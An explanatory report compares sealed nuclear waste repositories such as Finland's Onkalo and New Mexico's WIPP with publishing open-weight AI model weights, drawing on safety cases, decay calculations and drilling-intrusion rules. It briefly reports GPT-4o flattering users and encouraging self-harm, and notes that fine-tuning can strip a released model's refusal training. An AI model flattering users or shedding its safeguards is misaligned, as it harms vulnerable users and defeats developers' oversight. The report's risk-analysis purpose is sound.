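# How sealed radioactive waste repositories differ from released AI model weights, and which repository safety methods carry over

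## What is being compared: a sealed repository and a published model

A deep geological repository is a set of tunnels, vaults or silos, at least a few hundred metres down in stable rock, where a country puts its most dangerous radioactive waste with no plan to retrieve it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The operator who seals a repository and the developer who publishes a model both give up control of something that could hurt people, and neither can count on regaining control. Nuclear agencies have been working out for decades what an operator must show before sealing a repository, while AI developers have had a few years to work out what they must show before publishing a model.

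### The repository and its closure

Spent reactor fuel, and the high-level waste left over from reprocessing it, must stay away from people for hundreds of thousands of years, according to *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). A repository does this partly by containment, which keeps the radioactive atoms inside the waste and its packaging, and partly by isolation, which keeps the whole package far from the surface and from groundwater that people use.

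A sealed repository contains its waste with several barriers: the solid form of the waste, the canister, the backfill packed around it and the surrounding rock. The international standard, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2011), requires barriers that work through different physical and chemical processes, so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Nobody expects the barriers to hold everything forever, so the operator has to show that whatever escapes will do acceptably little harm.

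The standard distinguishes storage from disposal by whether the operator intends to retrieve the waste later. In disposal the operator has no such intention, though retrieval may still be physically possible.

A repository goes through years of site selection and design, then decades of operation in which staff bring in waste and watch over it. Operation ends with closure, when the operator fills and seals the tunnels and shafts, takes down the surface buildings and leaves the facility in its final state. The NEA defines closure as the administrative and technical actions meant to "negate the need for continued active control". The time after closure is called the post-closure period.

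In that period the safety of a deep repository must not depend on anyone's upkeep. IAEA's reason is that people may stop doing the maintenance, and the cumulative chance that they have stopped grows over time. Suppose that each year there is a one in a thousand chance that a society gives up guarding and repairing its site. The chance that it has given up by year *n* is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 percent after a century, 63 percent after a thousand years and close to certainty after ten thousand, when the waste is still dangerous. NEA adds that future societies may have no interest in keeping up the controls, or may no longer be able to.

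Another reason is moral, since waste producers and the operator should meet as much of their responsibility as possible through disposal and leave little of it to later generations.

The rule limits what the operator may count on, but it does not stop anyone from looking after the site, and NEA is careful not to discourage this. Governments can restrict drilling on the land, keep archives, put up markers and go on monitoring, but the operator may not assume that records and markers will keep intruders out for more than a few centuries. IAEA is less strict about shallow facilities for short-lived waste, where the operator may rely on some institutional control for tens to hundreds of years, though never as the main source of safety. Some countries also require that waste remain retrievable after closure, but providing for this does not lower the safety standard the operator must meet.

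### What publishing the weights does

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find these numbers by training the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

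Most people use a hosted model through an app or an API (a programming interface). They never handle the model's files, because it runs on machines that the developer controls. When a developer publishes the weights, users can run their own copies. People often call this open source, but the term is usually wrong because developers tend not to release the training code and data.

There are good reasons to publish a model. Researchers can study it directly, people can run it without sending private data to a company, and groups that could never afford to train such a system can build on one. Much of that building is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on additional data. A small team can fine-tune a model for a minority language or for medical note-taking. Someone else can use the same procedure to undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

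A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not reverse.

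A developer that publishes a model's weights loses other controls besides the ability to withdraw it. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, cut off people who break its rules, and run filters that block harmful requests and answers. It can also release filters with published weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also has no central point from which to see what people are doing with their copies. Developers can partly make up for these losses by embedding a fingerprint that helps trace modified versions to their source, or by studying abuse of a comparable hosted model and guessing that users of the open one are trying similar things. The framework does not claim that these measures fully replace the lost controls.

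The developer can always patch a model by publishing a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and someone who finds the flaw useful has a reason to keep the old one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as an obstacle for casual malicious users. Removal does little against a determined one, because other people will have kept copies.

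### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a main claim, arguments for that claim, and evidence for each argument. For a repository, the claim might be that natural processes will never expose a representative person living nearby to more than 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year, the IAEA's ceiling for designers. The operator might argue that the canister will stay intact until most of the short-lived radioactivity has decayed, and that the backfill and rock will slow the escape of the rest. The evidence could include corrosion tests, groundwater measurements, computer models, and studies of how similar materials have lasted in nature or in ancient structures.

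The safety assessment, which calculates doses and their uncertainties, is only one part of the safety case. In the rest of the case, the operator has to justify trusting the calculation and list the questions that remain open. The operator starts the case early and expands it as the project proceeds. A first version can rest on generic assumptions about the rock, but the version that supports a construction licence needs data from the site. NEA also expects the people who wrote the case to state their confidence in it, and leaves their audience to decide how much of that confidence to share.

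Safety cases were used in other industries before they were used for waste. In industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety once meant following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made companies think hard about their own systems, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to that reaction. In waste disposal, the page for NEA's *The Integration Group for the Safety Case (IGSC) Symposium 2013* (2013) credits one of the agency's expert groups with introducing the modern concept, which an NEA document of 1999 then developed and other countries adopted.

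Interest in applying the method to frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, dates largely from 2024. Buhl and colleagues list proposals from academics, including Clymer and colleagues, from Geoffrey Irving at the UK government's AI safety institute, and from the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their own paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a sketch of what a safety case might contain. The claim in the sketch is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The supporting argument is that the model could not do that much damage even if it tried, because its capabilities fall below limits set by experts. Test results and reports from outside testers serve as evidence. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not say that such a case would be sound.

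Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. The main reported complaint against the method is that a safety case can create false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

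### The resemblance

Closing a repository and publishing a model are both steps that nobody can reliably undo. The argument in the safety case for either one therefore has to be complete beforehand, and it has to remain true when the party that made it can no longer act.

For a repository, both demands are explicit. The IAEA requires the safety case on which the regulator authorises closure to include plans for the post-closure period, and the operator's licence eventually ends. For a model, the step comes when the first person who means to keep a copy downloads it. Until then, the developer can change anything, including the decision to release. Afterwards, if the developer discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can do little more than warn people.

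Most safety cases do not have to meet the second demand. Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as precedents, and all of these have someone in charge who can intervene, for example by grounding the aircraft or shutting down the reactor. Their sketch of a safety case for frontier AI also assumes an operator. Users reach the model only through an API, an automated monitor reports suspicious activity to staff, and the developer allows a margin for later gains in capability, including gains from further training. If improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. Once the weights are published, staff cannot see how the copies are used, the developer cannot tell when someone's fine-tuning has used up the margin, and a new safety case changes nothing about the copies already released. Buhl and colleagues do count publishing weights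 as a form of deployment, but the case they sketch is for a system with an operator. Repository engineers have had to write safety cases for systems without one.

A repository operator assumes as a precaution that no one will control the site, though in practice a government may well guard it for a century or more. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses most control over them within days. This difference helps the comparison, because the waste engineers' pessimistic assumption describes what actually happens to a published model.

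The word "irreversible" needs qualifying for both sealing a repository and publishing a model's weights. People with mining equipment could dig up a sealed repository, and hosting sites can delete files. But an operator may not use the possibility of retrieval to justify a weaker repository, and a developer would be unwise to treat deletion as a safeguard. Both have time to learn beforehand. An operator has decades before sealing in which it can still remove waste if the safety case missed something important. A developer can create a much shorter learning period through staged release, gradually widening access before publishing the weights.

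Writers on open-weight models have arrived at parts of the same rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for developers to base release decisions on concrete, testable safety criteria, and not to release a model that fails them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment has to cover what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The legal positions are much less similar, since a repository operator needs a regulator's approval to close the site, whereas most AI risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed it in early 2026. The repository precedent therefore concerns what a good safety argument would have to contain, regardless of who requires one.

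A short search found no published work that compares closing a repository with releasing model weights. The comparison here is therefore this report's own analysis, based on two separate literatures, and specialists in either field may find faults in it. NEA wrote in the foreword to its 2013 document that it hoped safety experts in other fields would take an interest.

The repository precedent might not apply to published models, for four reasons. Weights do not decay as radioactive waste does. Repository assessments deal mainly with accidental intrusion, but people modify weights on purpose. The software and other models around a published model change within months, much faster than the deep rock around a repository. A repository must keep radiation doses below a fixed limit, whereas developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models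 and other tools already pose.

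## Finland's Onkalo repository: a hazard that decays

On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government gave the waste company Posiva a licence to operate Onkalo, a repository for spent nuclear fuel in the bedrock at Olkiluoto on the country's west coast. No such repository had received an operating licence before. Construction had begun 22 years earlier, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

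The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva cannot start burying them until Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, STUK, has inspected the facility. It plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year and to continue until the 2120s, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). It will then backfill and close the tunnels, and the Finnish state will take responsibility for the fuel. The post-closure period will begin in about a century, so hardly anyone who worked on the safety case will be alive to see it.

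### Fuel, canister, clay and rock

Spent fuel consists of ceramic uranium dioxide pellets in long metal tubes. It leaves the reactor hot and intensely radioactive, so operators cool it for decades. When it is ready for disposal, about a thousandth of its original radiation remains, according to Mid Copeland GDF Community Partnership's *Finland first country to start final disposal of spent fuel*. The fuel is still lethal at close range without shielding. The pellets themselves count as a barrier, because uranium dioxide dissolves extremely slowly in oxygen-free groundwater.

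Posiva seals the fuel in a canister with two layers. A cast-iron insert bears the load from groundwater pressure, swelling clay and perhaps one day an ice sheet, and a copper shell around the insert resists corrosion. Each canister gets its own hole in the floor of a tunnel. Posiva drilled the first hole in August 2026. It is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, in rock that is 1.9 billion years old (Nuclear News, *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository*, 2026).

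Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, fills the space between canister and rock. The swollen clay stops water from flowing past the canister, so dissolved substances can only diffuse through the clay, very slowly. This slows both corrosive chemicals moving towards the canister and radioactive atoms moving away from it. The clay also deforms slightly if the rock shifts. More clay fills the tunnel above, partly to stop the bentonite from expanding upwards and losing density, and a concrete plug closes the tunnel.

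At a depth of about 430 metres, the rock keeps the waste away from people and from most of what happens at the surface. It also has to remain mechanically stable, carry little groundwater, keep that water's chemistry from damaging the copper and clay, and slow the movement of any radioactive material that escapes.

The Finnish regulator STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018) requires the engineered barriers for spent fuel, together rather than individually, to limit releases into the rock effectively for at least about 10,000 years. The operator, Posiva, must set a performance target for each barrier function. In its *Interim Summary Safety Case* (2010), Posiva expected the canisters to contain their radioactivity for hundreds of thousands of years or more, with a few possible exceptions. STUK's own assessment looked at 100,000 years and up to a million, according to World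 Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026).

### How the hazard falls

The barriers can be mortal because the waste is too. Each radioactive isotope has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. If A0 is the activity at the start (the number of decays per second) and T is the half-life, the activity after a time t is

A(t) = A0 × 2^(−t/T)

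Caesium-137 causes much of the radiation from spent fuel in the first centuries. Its half-life is about 30 years, so after 300 years, or ten half-lives, about a thousandth of it is left (2^(−10) = 1/1,024). A canister that lasts even a few centuries therefore contains the caesium-137 until nearly all of it has decayed.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years. Finnish rules require the engineered barriers to perform well for at least 10,000 years, after which 75 percent of the plutonium remains. About 6 percent remains after 100,000 years, and less than one part in a trillion after a million years. Because so much plutonium remains after the required period, the case for containing it also relies on its low solubility and its tendency to bind to clay and rock.

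Decay does little to reduce the hazard from some other isotopes. Iodine-129 has a half-life of nearly 16 million years, so about 96 percent of it remains after the first million. The fuel contains little of it and it is only weakly radioactive, but it moves easily with water. For isotopes like this, safety comes from slow release and dilution. A few decay products become more abundant for a time. Radium-226, for example, builds up in old fuel as the uranium and thorium above it in the decay chain break down.

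Even these exceptions are predictable. Physicists can use the half-lives and the starting inventory to calculate how much radium the fuel will contain in the year 200,000. Nothing that happens to a buried canister will change those half-lives, and neither will any future invention. A repository engineer may be wrong about the clay or the copper, but knows what the canister will contain on any given date with a precision that few other safety engineers have.

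### The limits and the calculated doses

For the first several thousand years, Finland requires that the most exposed people receive a dose of less than 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) a year, a third of the IAEA ceiling. Guide YVL D.5 describes these people as a self-sufficient family or small village near the site, with a small lake and a shallow well. Average doses for larger groups living around a big lake or on the coast must not exceed 1 to 10 percent of that limit.

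After that period, the limit changes from a dose to the amount of each isotope that reaches the living environment in a year. A dose depends on what people eat, where they get their water and how they live, and nobody can know this about Olkiluoto in 50,000 years, when it may be under ice. STUK sets the later limits in gigabecquerels (GBq), each equal to a billion decays per second. The limit is 0.03 GBq a year for long-lived isotopes of plutonium, radium and similar elements, 0.1 for iodine-129, 3 for technetium-99 and 100 for palladium-107. Under the general standard behind these limits, the repository's effects may not exceed those of natural radioactive material in the earth's crust.

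An operator cannot release every isotope up to its limit at once. If R is the yearly release of an isotope and C is its limit, the operator adds up R/C for all the isotopes, and the total must stay below one. Suppose a repository released 0.01 GBq of plutonium and 0.05 GBq of iodine-129 a year. The total would be 0.33 + 0.50 = 0.83, which is allowed. Releasing 1 GBq of technetium-99 as well would add 0.33 and bring the total above one, even though each isotope would be well below its own limit.

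The operator still has to estimate doses in the later analysis, using simplified models of several possible future landscapes. Finland may drop the switch from dose limits to release limits. STUK's draft regulation *Strålsäkerhetscentralens föreskrift om långtidssäkerheten vid slutförvaring av kärnavfall* (2025) refers only to dose limits in a planned new Nuclear Energy Act and mentions no release limits.

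In its construction-licence safety case, which STUK reviewed in 2015, Posiva compares the calculated results of several scenarios with these limits. The base scenario is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that at least one canister is buried with a manufacturing defect.

| What Posiva assumed | Calculated result | What it has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| One defective canister, other barriers work; first 10,000 years | Far below the limit | 0.1 mSv a year |
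| The same, after 10,000 years | About 1/10,000 of the limit | Release limits |
| Barriers perform worse than planned, after 10,000 years | About 1/1,000 of the limit | Release limits |
| Canister insert corrodes fast, and the resistance to escape vanishes after 15,000 years | About a tenth of the limit | Release limits |
| Rock movement breaks a canister 200 years after closure | About 3 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year, after allowing for probability |

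The 3 mSv dose in the last row is thirty times the dose constraint, but the rock movement passes because Finnish rules let the operator multiply the dose from an unlikely event by the probability of receiving it, where that probability can be estimated. For example, a 3 mSv dose with a probability of one in a hundred counts as 0.03 mSv. The result depends on how accurate the probability estimate is, and a family exposed by such an event would still receive the full dose. Accidental drilling into the waste is treated separately.

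STUK commissioned its own calculations of Posiva's cases in 2015 and found no significant differences from Posiva's results. This checked the arithmetic more than the choice of cases, which was one of the things STUK wanted improved. In its review of the safety case, STUK accepted that the results showed the closed facility to be safe, but asked Posiva to clarify its arguments and reduce the uncertainties about how the barriers would perform. STUK's positive assessment of August 2026 followed years of further work and still proposed an early update of the long-term safety case.

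### The argument about copper

The sharpest scientific dispute about this kind of repository concerns the canisters' copper shell. Finland's design came from Sweden, where the waste company SKB plans to bury about 6,000 similar canisters at Forsmark. The designers favored copper because it should barely corrode in water without oxygen, and groundwater at repository depth contains practically none. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm challenged this, reporting experiments in which copper seemed to react with pure, oxygen-free water and release hydrogen. If the reaction continued long enough, canisters could fail far sooner than planned.

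Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023) give the Swedish regulator's reply in *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel*. They agree that copper can react with water to form copper oxide and hydrogen, but the reaction stops once the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about a billionth of a bar. The critics' measurements implied a pressure a million times higher, which would require a different corrosion product, probably a copper hydroxide. Other laboratories have tried to isolate that substance but have never positively identified it.

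Strömberg and colleagues then argue that the repository would limit the reaction even if the critics were right about the chemistry. The copper can keep corroding only if hydrogen escapes, and the hydrogen would have to diffuse out through the clay and rock. In a field experiment at the Äspö underground laboratory in Sweden, copper that had spent 20 years in hot clay was about as corroded as copper removed after only a few years. This suggests that oxygen left over from installation caused most of the corrosion early on and then ran out. But some of the 20-year copper showed the beginnings of sulphide corrosion, which SKB already counts as the main long-term threat to the canister.

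The reply is persuasive on the original claim, though it comes from officials defending advice they had given their own government. Sulphide is harder to dismiss, and they calculate how fast it could reach the copper. In one deliberately harsh case, which assumes high sulphide levels and badly eroded clay around every canister, only a handful of the 6,000 canisters fail within a million years.

If every canister had already failed on the day of closure, leaving only clay and rock between the fuel and the surface, the calculated dose to the most exposed people would peak at around 1 millisievert (1,000 microsieverts) a year, similar to natural background radiation. That would not be a catastrophe, but it would break the rules. It is ten times the Finnish dose constraint and about seventy times the dose that corresponds to Sweden's risk limit, which SKB puts at 14 microsieverts a year. In SKB's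 central corrosion case, the dose peaks at 0.2 microsieverts. Readers who distrust the copper chemistry can use these results to see how much depends on it. The Swedish government approved the Forsmark repository in January 2022.

### Uranium ore and ancient reactors

A dose in the distant future means little to most people, so waste agencies often compare spent fuel with the uranium ore it came from. They calculate how harmful a quantity of fuel would be if people swallowed all of it, then do the same for the ore mined to make it. The fuel is far more harmful when it leaves the reactor, but the difference shrinks as its isotopes decay, and eventually the two are equally harmful. Posiva estimates that the radioactivity will take hundreds of thousands of years to fall to normal background levels, according to The Durango Herald.

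The comparison with uranium ore gives the hazard a natural endpoint, after which the repository resembles ore that was already in the ground. That endpoint is not necessarily harmless, since uranium ore can contaminate wells and has made miners ill. The comparison also ignores how easily each substance moves. Iodine-129, for example, adds little to the total toxicity of old fuel, but it moves easily and can still matter a good deal in a drinking-water calculation.

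Some ore deposits also provide evidence of how barriers perform over 100,000 years or more, far longer than any laboratory corrosion test can run. Geologists call these deposits natural analogues. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a rich body of uranium ore has been enclosed in clay more than 400 metres underground for over a billion years, and there is no radioactive trace of it at the surface.

About two billion years ago, a nuclear chain reaction started naturally in uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon. This was possible because natural uranium then contained a larger share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so it decays faster than the more common uranium-238, whose half-life is 4.47 billion years. Calculating back from today's share of 0.7 percent gives nearly 4 percent at the time, about what a modern power reactor uses.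 Groundwater slowed the neutrons, and the reaction ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years, producing the same kinds of waste as a nuclear power station.

The plutonium at Oklo decayed long ago into uranium-235, and the position of that uranium shows that the plutonium barely moved. Some of the more soluble and gaseous products did escape. Oklo had no copper canister and its geology differs from Finland's, so it cannot show that Onkalo as a whole is safe. Geologists can also study only the deposits that survived, not those that dissolved and washed away. Natural analogues like Oklo are most useful for checking particular mechanisms, such as whether plutonium travels through wet rock. Finnish regulators use them as supporting evidence, and STUK's draft regulation would still require comparisons with natural conditions alongside the dose calculations.

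### Weights have no half-life

A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. Disks fail, but if each of a thousand copies independently had a 10 percent chance of surviving the next decade, the chance of losing them all would be 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^(−46). In practice people also make new copies, and they can use a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that no digit has changed.

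An old model's file is as capable as it was on the day of release, even if people lose interest in it, the software that runs it goes out of date, or the model adds less danger because better ones are available.

People can usually get more out of the file over time. They can fine-tune the model on better data, connect it to tools such as a web browser, let it work longer on each answer, or wrap it in software that splits a task into steps and checks the results. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published improvements of this kind and measured each by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20, while fine-tuning typically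 cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling*, published in early 2025 by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in September 2024. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. The researchers fine-tuned it on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took less than half an hour on 16 specialised chips, and the score rose to 15. They then raised the score to 17 without changing the weights again. Whenever the model was about to finish, their software added the word "Wait", and the model continued and sometimes caught its own mistake.

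The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), fine-tuning the base version of the same Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the same contest, equivalent to almost 22 problems. Alibaba had released both versions four months earlier.

These results show that a model's score at release can be a poor guide to what the same weights can do months later, after further training. They do not show that someone could cheaply double a model's usefulness to a bomb-maker, because the test had only thirty problems and school mathematics is not a dangerous ability. In both cases the training examples came from a stronger, newer model, so every advance at the frontier gives people better material for improving models that are already in circulation.

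Cheaper hardware has an effect that the decay formula describes neatly. Suppose that the cost of a given amount of computation halves every two years. If misusing a model costs C0 on the day of release, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/2)

The cost of fine-tuning halves every two years, so a job that costs a million dollars at release costs about 31,000 dollars after ten years and under 1,000 after twenty. Those ten halvings take twenty years, while caesium-137 needs 300 years to go through ten half-lives. Caesium's decay reduces the hazard, but the falling cost of fine-tuning weakens a protection against misuse. A developer who argues that misuse would be too expensive is relying on a protection that weakens while the hazard remains.

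There must be a ceiling on how capable a released model can become. A file of fixed size holds a fixed amount of information, techniques for improving a model overlap, and no amount of fine-tuning will turn a small model from 2019 into a frontier system. Tools can get around some of this by supplying knowledge that the weights lack. But nobody has a formula for the ceiling, and a safety case for released weights needs at least an estimate of it. Posiva can treat the inventory at closure as very nearly the worst it will face, and can calculate the exceptions. A developer's release-day test, if done honestly, gives a lower bound on the model's later capabilities. For published weights, the safety margin that Buhl and colleagues ask for has to be large enough at the start.

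### What could serve as an analogue

For a developer, the closest equivalent to Oklo is the record of models that others have already released. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is one of the older cases. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse, then published progressively larger versions until November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Seven years later the weights are still available to anyone.

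This record is good evidence that released weights persist, that people modify them, and that improvements begin within weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the next release will do no harm. Oklo provides evidence about plutonium because plutonium was present there, but GPT-2 struggled to stay coherent for a page, so its lack of known harm has little bearing on a model that can guide someone through laboratory work. Harm from models is also harder to observe. Geologists can drill at Oklo and measure where the waste went, whereas people who misuse a model rarely announce it. Years without a known disaster may therefore mean that none occurred or that nobody detected one.

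Developers badly need to know how much a model's abilities can grow after release, and researchers could help by using old weights as geologists use ore deposits, to test one mechanism at a time. Because the files never change, anyone can take a model from 2023, apply the best current fine-tuning and tools, and compare the result with what its developer measured at release. The Alibaba model is one such data point, having solved 8 problems at the start and about 22 within four months. Repeating the comparison across many models, with tests of dangerous abilities instead of contest mathematics, would show how fast the gains come, where they level off and how much they vary. A developer could then base its safety margin on how much earlier release-day tests had underestimated what models could later do.

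## Drilling rules for repositories: people who break in by accident

Posiva calculated most of its doses by assuming that nobody disturbs the repository. But over thousands of years, somebody looking for water, oil or ore may drill into one without knowing it is there. Waste specialists call this human intrusion. A borehole can pass straight through rock, clay and canister, so barriers that protect a village from slow leaks may do little to protect a driller who pulls up a piece of the waste.

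### Why intrusion has separate rules

In *Role of Human Intrusion in Decision-Making for Radioactive Waste Disposal*, a report on an IAEA project about intrusion, Seitz, Kumano and colleagues (2016) point out that disposal collects waste in one place to keep it away from people, which makes that place hazardous to anyone who disturbs it. Spreading the waste thinly through the environment would leave nothing to drill into, but it would expose everybody. Deep burial and surviving records are the most effective ways to deter accidental intruders, but neither can rule out intrusion.

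The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries base their radiation rules on, therefore treats a drilling accident differently from a leaking canister. *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (Weiss, Larsson and colleagues, 2013) sets out its advice on deep repositories. An operator must keep to the IAEA standard's dose constraint of 0.3 mSv a year when designing for the way the repository is expected to evolve, including some unlikely events. This constraint does not apply to inadvertent intrusion. The operator has to choose a site and a design that make intrusion less likely, and may calculate the effects of severe events to see how robust the repository is. For those calculations, Weiss and colleagues suggest much looser yardsticks of a few mSv a year for a lasting exposure, or 20 to 100 mSv in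 the first year of an emergency.

The rules protect a family that drills into a repository by mistake less than a family living beside a slow leak. This is hard to avoid once a country has decided to concentrate its waste, but it means that a repository can pass its intrusion assessment with doses that would be too high in its assessment for slow leaks.

### Assuming the borehole

Nobody can predict how often people will drill at a given spot 5,000 years from now, or with what equipment. Most waste agencies therefore use a stylised scenario, a simplified event that they assume will happen so that they can calculate its consequences without estimating its likelihood. By convention, they also assume that future drillers will use present-day technology.

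SKB's *Handling of future human actions, PSAR version* (2023) contains four such scenarios for SFR, a Swedish repository for short-lived waste under the bed of the Baltic Sea. The waste is far less dangerous than spent fuel, and only 60 to 120 metres of rock cover it. SKB assumes people will remember the site for at least 300 years after closure. In one scenario, a crew later drills through a vault and handles a one-metre core of waste, and each member receives at most 0.014 mSv. Someone who then spends a year building on ground containing the drilling debris receives up to 0.022 mSv, and someone who grows vegetables there receives up to 0.0036 mSv a year.

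The largest dose comes from a household well. SKB assumes that a family drills it into a vault around the year 3000, when rising land will have lifted about three quarters of the site above the sea. Drinking the water gives them up to 1.3 mSv a year, more than four times the ICRP constraint. For intrusion, however, SKB applies an IAEA criterion under which doses below 1 mSv warrant no further precautions and doses from 1 to 20 mSv warrant reasonable efforts at the design stage. SKB says it made that effort by putting the waste underground. The other two scenarios, a dam and a rock cavern, change the flow of groundwater without touching the vaults and add little to the dose.

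SKB gives none of these events a probability, because it sees no scientific basis for one.

In November 2024 the Swiss waste company Nagra applied for a general licence for a repository in a clay formation at Nördlich Lägern. People have little reason to drill there because the region has no significant oil, gas, salt or ore. The canisters of high-level waste would also be very small targets for a drill. *Considerations of Future Human Actions for a Deep Geological Repository in Switzerland* (Wuest, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes Nagra's borehole scenarios, which run from 100 to 50,000 years after closure. The doses to people in the region stay below the Swiss limit, even though Nagra includes a route for radioactive material to escape that it considers implausible in clay. Swiss rules exclude the drilling crew from the calculation, whereas SKB in Sweden includes them, so a claim that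 a repository is robust against intrusion covers different people in the two countries.

American regulators went further for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned but never built a repository for spent fuel. Two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations define the accident. *What are the circumstances of the human intrusion?* requires the US Department of Energy (DOE) to assume that people looking for groundwater drill exactly one borehole, using methods now common in the region. The borehole passes through a degraded waste package into the aquifer below, and nobody seals it carefully afterwards. The DOE cannot argue that such a hit is unlikely. *Human intrusion scenario* adds that no solid waste falls into the hole and that only material carried to the aquifer by water counts, so the DOE does not have to count anything the drill brings up.

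### Counting boreholes in New Mexico

The rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico does require an estimate of how many times drilling will hit the repository. WIPP holds waste from the American weapons programme, contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. It lies 655 metres down in a bed of salt 610 metres thick, according to the New Mexico Environment Department (2026). The salt lets almost no water through and slowly creeps inwards to close gaps. *Influencing Future Exploratory Drilling Rates* (Van Luik, Patterson and Kirkes) reports that if nobody drills, releases are essentially zero over the 10,000 years that the rules cover. But WIPP is in the Delaware Basin, one of the busiest oil and gas regions in the country, so its safety case is largely about drilling.

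*Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the DOE to count the deep boreholes drilled for resources in the basin over the past 100 years and to assume that drilling will continue at the same average rate. The DOE may assume that guards and fences prevent intrusion for no more than 100 years after closure.

For the first application, in 1996, the DOE counted 10,804 deep boreholes in a basin of 23,102 square kilometres. The yearly rate r is

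r = 10,804 / (23,102 km² × 100 years) = 0.00468 boreholes per km² per year

or 46.8 per square kilometre over 10,000 years. If the waste covers an area A, the expected number of hits N in a time t is

N = r × A × t

The DOE put the probability that nobody would ever hit the waste at 0.0041. For events that happen at random and independently, the chance of none is e^(−N), which equals 0.0041 when N is 5.5. This implies an area of about 0.118 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of the original mined area, and the sum becomes

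N = 0.00468 × 0.118 × 10,000 = 5.5 hits

The same N gives a 17 percent chance of exactly five hits, which agrees with the DOE's own result for the most likely number. (The calculation ignores the protected early years, which make only a small difference.)

The DOE's *Compliance Recertification Application 2019* (2019) lists several ways each hit can release waste. The drill bit grinds up the waste in its path, and the drilling fluid wears away more from the sides of the hole. If gas has built up in the repository, the sudden drop in pressure can blow solid waste into the borehole. Contaminated brine may rise to the surface during drilling, and more may seep out for thousands of years after the concrete plugs have decayed. The DOE simulates many random futures, adds up the releases in each, and compares the results with limits from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

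The rules do not require the DOE to analyse the effects of the methods companies use to extract oil or gas after drilling, as EPA (2010) confirms.

The DOE must renew the application every five years, and the basin has changed a lot since 1996. The rates below come from the DOE's *Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2010), a DOE presentation (2021) and the DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024). The expected hits are all calculated with the same area of 0.118 square kilometres.

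| Year and purpose | Boreholes per km² in 10,000 years | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 application | 46.8 | 5.5 |
| 2004 application | 52.5 | 6.2 |
| 2009 application | 58.5 | 6.9 |
| 2014 application | 67.3 | 7.9 |
| 2019 application | 99.0 | 11.7 |
| 2023 monitoring report | 141.6 | 16.7 |

The 2014 figure matches the average of eight intrusions that Van Luik and colleagues report. The 2023 rate uses a revised formula; the old formula would have given about 146.

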